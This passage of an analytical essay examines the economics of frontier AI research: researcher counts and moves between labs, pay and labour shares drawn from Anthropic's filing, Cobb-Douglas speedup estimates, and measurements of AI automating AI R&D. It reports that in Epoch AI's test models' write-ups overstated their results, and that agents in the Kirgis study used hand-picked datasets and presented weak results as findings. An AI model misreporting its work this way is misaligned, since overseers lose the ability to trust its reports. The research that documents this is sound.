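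In this case, about 200 credited people, only some of them inventors, were enough to produce a model near the frontier, which supports the idea that the work takes few people. But they were different people from those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If several companies can each assemble such a group, the world has more than a few hundred capable researchers, even though no lab needs more than that.

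Other labs also keep fairly close behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 result in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best openly available model at cybersecurity tasks, matching the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. This suggests that the leaders' methods aren't beyond everyone else's reach. But following is easier than leading, because a follower knows that a result is possible and can often read roughly how it was achieved, so a short delay doesn't prove that Z.ai's researchers could have got there first.

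Much of the work is support for training rather than invention in the usual sense. Anthropic was advertising for people to build the simulated tasks its models practise on, people to manage the vendors who supply more of those tasks, and engineers to direct the design of data-center cooling. xAI had 27 openings for work on data from human labellers, which other labs mostly outsource. Denain and Hutcheson read such postings as clues to what a lab is short of. These jobs matter because bad practice tasks or an overheated cluster could easily cancel the benefit of a better optimizer.

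Many of these jobs fall between Shulman's two examples, inventing the transformer and cleaning one company's data. If Epoch AI is right to suspect that most of the gain in efficiency comes from better data, the count should include people who choose and prepare data for a frontier model, which could raise it from hundreds to thousands.

### When researchers change labs

If a few people are responsible for most of a lab's progress, the lab should fall behind when they leave, and the one that hires them should pull ahead. Many people have left labs in the last two years. In 2025 Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies for its new lab, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. By April 2026 it had also hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The bidding isn't only for inventors. The fifth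 to join, Joshua Gross, was a software engineer who had built the startup's main product, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). He now leads engineering teams at Meta.

In the most prominent move, Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. He is one of the transformer's eight authors, and Google had earlier paid over $2 billion to bring him and part of his startup's team back. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also describes Nvidia hiring the team around Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's authors. Soon afterwards Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly went back to OpenAI to work on AI systems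 that help improve later ones.

These moves fit a broader pattern. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only two for every one who left, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Of those who had left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together these three rivals took 60%, as one would expect if the labs were mostly drawing on the same people.

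Anthropic had the best ratio in 2025, with 22 arrivals for every departure, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic nonetheless lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when it should have been gaining if researchers decided the race. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, but he thinks its models did poorly relative to its competitors', with users disliking several of them while OpenAI's Astra impressed. This is one commentator's judgement of one quarter. Shazeer can't have had much to do with the change, because he had only just left Google and a new model takes months to train.

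In China, Zhipu lost Cheng to Moonshot and still produced the leading open model for cybersecurity. ByteDance's model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 important technical staff in 2025. An employee told 36Kr that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas, so that if a competitor hires away one whole team, the other can take over. If this works as described, even people in core positions are replaceable, although ByteDance has to pay twice as many of them.

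By contrast, Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance did seem to matter. 36Kr says his work there became the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's popular video model. But he already knew Alibaba's methods, so his success may be due more to that knowledge than to a shortage of people who could have done the job.

Labs tend to add people and chips together, so this evidence can't cleanly separate their effects. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending about 90 times as much, almost $40 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. Its staff grew about 18-fold from late 2023. If its models had improved faster than other labs' models, the extra chips would explain this at least as well as the new researchers.

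Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, and that many care about access to computing power. Researchers are therefore likely to join labs that are already doing well, so a lab's success could be the reason it attracts stars rather than the result of hiring them. And when someone leaves, their colleagues still know the methods that person taught them, so the damage to the lab might not appear for a year or more.

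Even the basic counts of hires and departures are uncertain. Zeki counted three people joining Meta for every one who left in 2025, while People in AI counted almost equal numbers joining and leaving in the year to August 2026. The ratio may have fallen that much, but the two firms also count different jobs over different periods. Testing whether 20 particular people matter requires better data, because both firms count hundreds of ordinary moves for every one like Shazeer's.

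## What researchers are paid and what share of research spending they take

Most reports of AI pay come from leaks, recruiters and salary websites. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) is a much better source for American researchers up to 2021. It links 42,000 AI researchers to the US Census Bureau's earnings records and follows them over two decades.

### Two decades of earnings records

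The team used the names and affiliations on academic papers to find the same people in employment records, and matched 63% of the author-paper pairs. The records cover over 95% of private-sector jobs and give each person's quarterly earnings and their employer's size, age and industry. The team counted anyone who had published mostly on AI or a closely related topic as an AI researcher.

In 2001 an AI researcher in industry had to earn $595,000 a year to be in the top 1%. By 2021 the threshold was $1.94 million (both figures are in 2015 dollars). At universities the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap between industry and universities grew about fivefold, from roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists of all kinds, the same gap grew by 75%.

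Most AI researchers earned far less than this. From 2011 to 2021, men doing AI research in industry averaged $158,000 a year and women $113,000. The sample included about 18,000 AI researchers in industry, so its top 1% was about 180 people. This number doesn't support popular estimates of a "few hundred people", though it is similar, because it depends on the size of the sample and because high pay doesn't show that these were the people inventing new methods.

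Top pay rose sharply in the early 2010s, around the time a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. After Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the share of young academics leaving each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other companies stayed flat.

Akcigit and colleagues also measured what happens to researchers who leave a university for a company. Leavers may differ from people who stay put, so the team compared them with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years later, the leavers were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and wrote about 65% fewer papers. They obtained about six times as many patents, though from a low base. They earned 63% more than the academic movers. For scientists in general,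 the premium for leaving was 23%.

The 63% raise suggests that pay is an imperfect measure of ability. A researcher is presumably about as able soon after a move as just before it, so most of the raise must reflect what the new employer can do with the work, or compensate for something the researcher gave up, such as the freedom to publish. The first explanation fits the superstar effect, in which pay grows with the size of the market that one person's work can reach. The drop in publishing also makes it even harder to count inventors from public papers.

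The study's data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The records count shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, but leave out unexercised options and any later gains on shares. Much of the money at today's frontier labs is in those two forms.

### The headline packages

Epoch AI's rough estimates of researcher pay in 2026 range from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a star at a frontier lab. The lower figures come from survey data, and those for ordinary lab researchers come from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The figure for stars comes from news reports, which vary a lot in reliability.

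One of the firmer figures is OpenAI's average stock-based compensation. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that it came to about $1.5 million per employee that year, across some 4,000 employees. That is about $6 billion in total. The average covers all staff, not only researchers, and leaves out salaries. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so employees can cash out mainly when the company arranges a sale.

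Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 were much larger and more disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was trying to keep his staff, said on a podcast that Meta was offering them signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that such offers went to a small number of leaders and were a mix of different things rather than signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta, called the $100 million signing bonus "fake news."

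Wired then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. A Meta spokesman replied that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the offers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years, or about $62.5 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported the largest figure, an offer to Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Meta called the description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

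All of these reports describe a few people receiving offers worth tens of millions of dollars a year. They don't show how much anyone will eventually receive, because most of the value is in shares that vest over several years, and people who leave early usually forfeit their unvested shares.

Chinese companies pay less at the very top, but still a great deal. A 36Kr report on the competition for AI staff there, carried by Wallstreetcn, has a headline about interns earning 5,000 yuan a day (about $700) and researchers earning over 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million). Like the report's counts of researchers, these figures come largely from recruiters and unnamed employees.

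### Pay at Anthropic

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which, to sell shares to the public, had to publish its accounts in a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that personnel cost the company $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $1.711 billion in the latest quarter, up from $489 million in the same quarter of 2025.

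The quarterly cost of $1.711 billion averages about $322,000 for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or $1.3 million a year. An estimated $1.1 billion of it was stock-based compensation. The rest, which includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $460,000 a year per employee. These averages cover all employees, not just researchers, and are slightly too low because Anthropic had fewer employees earlier in the quarter.

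Employees stand to gain far more than the cost shown in the accounts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values all the outstanding stock options and stock units (promises of shares, usually conditional on staying) at $232.5 billion, using the $83 price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026. That is almost $44 million per employee, or about 34 years of personnel cost at the current rate. The average is misleading mainly because early employees hold far more than recent ones. It also ignores the small price that option holders pay for their shares.

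At Anthropic, employees' wealth depends heavily on when they joined. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year let employees buy shares for an average of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Even administrative staff received stock. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, says that early junior employees should do better than people who took very senior jobs just before the listing. Hill's model suggests that 598 employees other than the founders, presumably not all of them star researchers, hold at least $100 million each.

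Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the 2025 pay of Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, at $720,250, with no new stock. But he ended that year holding about 13.9 million options from 2024, when he was hired, to buy shares at $1.30 each. At $83 a share, that many options would be worth over $1.1 billion. They vest over four years. Reports of his pay can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count the options, and neither figure measures skill at research.

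### How much of research spending goes to people

For the argument about AI copies, pay per person matters less than the labour share. This is the part of research spending that goes to people rather than computing power. Under some assumptions, it shows how much extra labour would speed up research.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving customers and up to $640 million for free access to its AI model, Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Personnel cost about $3.1 billion in the same six months, calculated by subtracting the latest quarter from the nine-month total.

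If all the staff did research, labour would take 34% of the combined $9 billion. But Anthropic doesn't report researchers' pay separately from that of other staff. Research made up 12% of the jobs Anthropic was advertising in March, though researchers probably earn more than the average employee and may be a larger share of the existing staff.

Research spending also includes things other than pay and compute, such as data. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so its total costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing leaves about $11.4 billion for research, administration and anything else, so research spending must be somewhat less than that. Tom's Hardware says research spending grew about fivefold in a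 year.

The compute figure has a similar problem because it combines experiments with final training runs and staff use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads." The theory is about compute for experiments, which could be a small part of the total. The ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024 and Inference Magazine's rough guess both imply that experiments take about a quarter of the combined compute for training and experiments. A quarter of $5.93 billion is about $1.5 billion.

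The labour share therefore depends enormously on what counts:

| Research labour | Cost in first half of 2026 | Share if all $5.93 billion of compute counts | Share if only a quarter of it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personnel cost | $3.1 billion | 34% | 68% |
| Half of personnel cost | $1.5 billion | 21% | 51% |
| Half of personnel cost, without stock | $0.55 billion | 9% | 27% |
| 12% of personnel cost | $0.37 billion | 6% | 20% |

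The row without stock is based on the assumption that stock made up the same share of pay in those six months as in the following quarter. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of about a third is well inside the range, but the range is so wide that almost any other plausible estimate would be too.

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman said that DeepMind had spent more on salaries than on experiment compute. That could be true of a lab today, even though compute budgets have grown much larger. Only Anthropic knows what share of the $5.93 billion goes to experiments. If it is a quarter, the company's personnel cost of $3.1 billion is about twice its experiment compute. If it is three quarters, experiment compute is about $4.4 billion, which is more than the whole payroll.

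### From a cost share to a speedup

If labour and compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, with an exponent of 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, then 1% more labour raises research effort by about 0.3%, and 1% more compute raises it by about 0.7%.

A lab with $10 billion to divide between labour and compute should spend $3 billion on labour and $7 billion on compute. At that split, 1% more labour costs $30 million and brings a gain of 0.3%, while 1% more compute costs $70 million and brings a gain of 0.7%. A gain of 0.1% therefore costs $10 million either way, and the lab can't do better by moving money between the two. If it spent $5 billion on each instead, 1% more of either would cost $50 million, but compute would bring the larger gain, so the lab should move money towards compute.

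Labour's share of the budget is then 30%, the same as its exponent. An outsider can therefore infer the exponent from the budget alone and calculate the effect of more labour. With 900 times as much labour, as in Forethought's interviews, research effort rises by a factor of 900^0.1, or about 2, if labour's share is 10%, and by a factor of 900^0.3, or about 7.7, if it is 30%.

Those two results fit the sceptics' view better than Aschenbrenner's. His tenfold speedup would need a labour share of about 34% even with no parallelisation penalty. If a penalty halved the exponent again, the 7.7-fold rise in effort would make progress only 2.8 times as fast.

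But the shares in the table run from 6% to 68%, and the same formula turns them into anything from a 1.5-fold to a 99-fold rise in effort. Someone who wanted a small speedup could count only research staff and include every training run, while counting the whole payroll and only the experiments would give a large one. Even in the middle rows, a 21% share gives a fourfold rise and a 51% share gives a 32-fold one. A lab could fairly easily produce better accounts, which would narrow this range.

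### Why the inference may fail

Even with perfect accounts, the calculation assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price. As Greenblatt pointed out, labs can't hire top researchers on those terms. When a lab raises its offers to attract one more person, it may also have to raise everyone else's pay.

Suppose that labour takes 20% of a lab's budget, but that hiring one more researcher costs twice that person's salary because colleagues demand raises. The lab will then stop hiring while a dollar of salary still contributes twice as much as a dollar spent on chips, so labour's true exponent is a third instead of a fifth. Multiplying labour by 900 would raise effort almost tenfold, compared with about fourfold if the exponent were a fifth.

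Chips are scarce as well, which pushes the estimate the other way. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment," and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill for early 2026 therefore reflects forecasts it made in late 2024 or 2025, rather than what it would have chosen in early 2026. If a lab wanted more chips at the price it paid than it could get, chips contribute more than their share of the budget implies, and labour contributes less. It isn't obvious which shortage is worse.

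Share prices distort the labour side further. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 stock units, which it valued at $9.26 million. They were worth about $30 million by the end of the year and $143 million at the listing price. Accounting rules generally fix the cost of such an award when the company grants it, so the later gains don't increase Anthropic's recorded costs. But if the company grants a recruit the same number of shares after the price has risen, it records a much higher cost. Rising AI share prices can therefore increase labour's portion of research spending without any change in what researchers contribute.

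The accounts can also understate the cost. Anthropic's stock units depended on its listing, so their cost didn't appear in the figures for the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion for them if it had listed on June 30. Including it would almost double personnel cost for the half-year and raise the table's top left share from 34% to 50%, though some of the stock pays for earlier work. Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of stock-unit cost to record, over an average of about two years, so its labour share could jump after the listing for reasons unrelated to research.

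The most serious difficulty is that labour and compute may not combine in the Cobb-Douglas way at all. A cost share shows what a little more labour would do at the lab's present mix of people and chips. How quickly the benefit fades as labour grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, the number that Whitfill and Wu couldn't pin down. Take a lab where labour is 20% of costs and multiply its labour by 900:

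- If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises about 46-fold.
- If it is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, effort rises about fourfold.
- If it is 0.5, effort rises by only 25%, and even unlimited labour would add no more.

The budget is the same in all three cases, so most of the disagreement about AI copies of researchers would remain even if we knew the labour share exactly. The cost-share calculation is best treated as the middle case of a wide range.

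### Compute's share as a sign of automation

The split between people and chips may be more useful for tracking change than for predicting a speedup. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies report the capital share of their AI research spending, as one of 14 measures of how far AI has taken over the work. They define it as

100 × compute costs for research ÷ total research spending

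where the total includes labour, compute and other costs. As AI systems take over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to the chips that run those systems. Chan and colleagues consider the measure easy to produce, because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. It would also give away less than many alternatives, since it reveals no particular technique. They suggest that governments could collect it confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry.

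They acknowledge that the capital share can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on researchers and $7 billion on compute, for a capital share of 70%. If it replaces half of its researchers with AI systems that need $500 million of chips, the share rises to 83%. But the share would also reach 83% if the lab kept every researcher and spent $15 billion on compute to build a larger model. Changes in chip prices or waste could have the same effect.

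To tell these cases apart, Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of compute by purpose. If a lab's own use of AI grows much faster than its customers' use, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth. Anthropic has disclosed figures similar to this breakdown. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly personnel cost, excluding stock, in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

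Personnel cost without stock was about $200 million a month in the third quarter, so the internal use in April was probably worth about that much. The chips behind it may have cost far less, perhaps nearer $30 million, because Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. But a company that can't meet demand gives up a sale whenever its staff use the chips, so the customer price is a reasonable measure of what Anthropic was willing to forgo. The figure covers sales and operations staff as well as researchers, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work was useful. Still, it is hard to explain 250-fold growth in use over eight months by hiring.

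Anthropic's published costs can be used to roughly estimate the capital share. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. That implies they rose from about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026. Subtracting the first six months of each year leaves about $2 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. On these figures, compute rose from about 81% to 85% of combined compute and personnel costs. This share includes the chips that serve customers, so it is not the measure that Chan and colleagues want.

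By contrast, compute fell as a share of all Anthropic's costs, from 58% in 2025 ($7.33 billion of $12.65 billion), according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, to about 53% in the first half of 2026. Sales and marketing costs had grown 16-fold, mostly because partners who resell Claude take a cut. Because an outsider could cite either trend, a figure for research alone would be useful.

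Even an accurate figure for the capital share of research spending could come too late to be useful as a warning. Chan and colleagues warn that AI might take over nearly all of the research process while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the capital share. Before that happens, the people doing the remaining tasks may become more valuable because each directs far more work. If labs bid up their pay fast enough, the capital share would fall even as automation advanced.

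## What AI can do of this work now, and what a copy costs

At the frontier labs of late 2026, people still make most of the decisions about what to try and whether a result is good. AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of running experiments and reading the results. Epoch AI lists over sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it.

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its own work AI does. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and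 none was at level 5. Anthropic got these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Those records miss decisions that nobody writes down, such as when a researcher drops a bad idea, so the figures may undercount what people contribute.

### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, as Rai reports from the company's prospectus. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code people rework before using it. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so these figures also help advertise its product.

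These engineers are not doing 45 times as much research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. If AI makes that part 45 times as fast, the coding takes about five minutes and the whole project takes just over six hours, so the researcher finishes projects only 1.6 times as fast.

In this example, code per day would also rise only 1.6-fold, because each project needs the same code as before. Even if AI also halved the other six hours, code per day would rise only 3.2-fold. Most of a 45-fold rise must therefore come from writing far more code per project. Some of the extra code, such as tests and charts, is probably useful. But people used to skip it because it wasn't worth their time, so it is worth less per line than the code they did write.

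Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026 and called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." The 45-fold figure came one quarter later. Even if the company counted somewhat differently for the two figures, code per engineer seems to have grown severalfold within months, and no measure of its models' progress grew nearly that much.

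Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for productivity. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). With a Cobb-Douglas formula and a weight of one third on code, eight times the code doubles output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic judged Claude's code about as good as its engineers' by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, but that doesn't show that the code is as concise.

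In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold, but such self-reports don't settle how much AI helps. On a straightforward reading, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

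Experiments with programmers also give reason for doubt. METR (2026) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. With the tools of late 2025, developers from the first study took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. The true gain may be larger, because the experiment probably missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. Today's agents are also much better. The trials matter now mainly because METR found that developers' estimates of their own speed could be quite unreliable.

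### Running experiments and reading the results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on the middle of the job. The company estimates that by October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give more of the breakdown by type of work:

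| Type of work | Tasks agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Anthropic's 90% measures how much code AI writes, while OpenAI's low rates for code measure how often an agent completes a task without help. If an engineer has to correct an agent three times, the work would count only toward the first measure. OpenAI also warns that its staff may hand over different tasks as the agents improve. If they now hand over harder ones, the rates understate the improvement.

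Agents at OpenAI now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), though OpenAI credits extra compute as well as agents. Like the sceptics, OpenAI cautions that compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

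The 58% for analysis makes AI's ability to interpret results look easier to assess than it is. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A wrong conclusion from an experiment doesn't crash or fail a test, as a faulty program often does, so a lab may spend weeks building on it.

### Choosing what to try

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The first two models tested had not seen the human method, and each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

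Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already covered the human method, so their results partly reflect memory. Repeats of this sort of test will have the same problem, because published methods soon end up in the training data of new models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by taking the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for chips and full web access to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

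The two agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and presented the negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They revised their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, mostly by adding caveats, and no draft was ever accepted. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

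The papers got overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark for any aspect of either paper was 3 out of 4, for originality. The agents seem to have been better at coming up with ideas than at spotting unfair tests of them, which a good supervisor would have caught on the first day.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models.

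Agents have done much better on some problems with a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for 800 hours in total. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Another Anthropic test involves making training code run faster. An experienced person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made it about 52 times as fast. But a clear score isn't always enough, since models fell far short on Epoch AI's task even though success there could also be measured.

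Inside the labs, people still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers mainly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who worked on pre-training said they had developed certain ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Researchers may be reluctant to credit software, but their accounts fit the experiments. One researcher thought their own judgement of ideas was still better than the AI's, but was not at all confident that this would last.

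### How much faster one lab is moving

None of these figures measures how much faster a whole lab improves its models with AI. The best-known estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the assessment and relied mainly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released.

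METR estimates overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but says the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Employees' estimates of their own productivity gains averaged about twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

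The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid AI progress, treats METR's estimate as the biggest reason for its new forecast, whose main conclusions thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. All the forecasters now think AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

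Eli Lifland, who helped write the slow-corporations argument, moved his median date for the automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Steadily doubling the pace would cut the three or four years left until 2030 to about two, which only moves the date to 2028. A 2027 date requires that the speedup keep growing or that AI be closer to the goal than he had thought. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that conclusion. thezvi puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

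METR's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by arguing that the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to tell by how much.

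The effect looks smaller in OpenAI's numbers. On its own index of the same kind, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024. However, the two indexes aren't identical and the periods overlap.

A survey of OpenAI's research staff gives a similar result. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If either loss would reduce output by the same amount, the Cobb-Douglas formula puts a weight of about 41% on labour and 59% on compute. With those weights, the answers imply that the agents raise the team's output by about 23%. People's guesses about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but the implied gain is far below twelvefold. The weight on labour is somewhat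 higher than Ho and Whitfill's estimate of a third.

The labs' formal statements differ too. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, but Anthropic based this on the models it expects rather than those it has. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably passed that threshold already. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

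### The price of an agent's time

Labs can't yet run a true AI copy of a researcher. But they can buy a year of an AI agent's time, and the price gives a first idea of what a copy might cost.

thezvi, in *AI #188*, gives the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, $2 for a million tokens read and $10 for a million written. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second all year. It also reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, because it has to keep going back over its files and earlier steps. It then writes 1.6 billion tokens, for about $16,000, and reads 32 billion, for about $63,000. The total is $79,000. Both assumptions about its working habits are guesses, and an agent that wrote twice as fast would cost twice as much.

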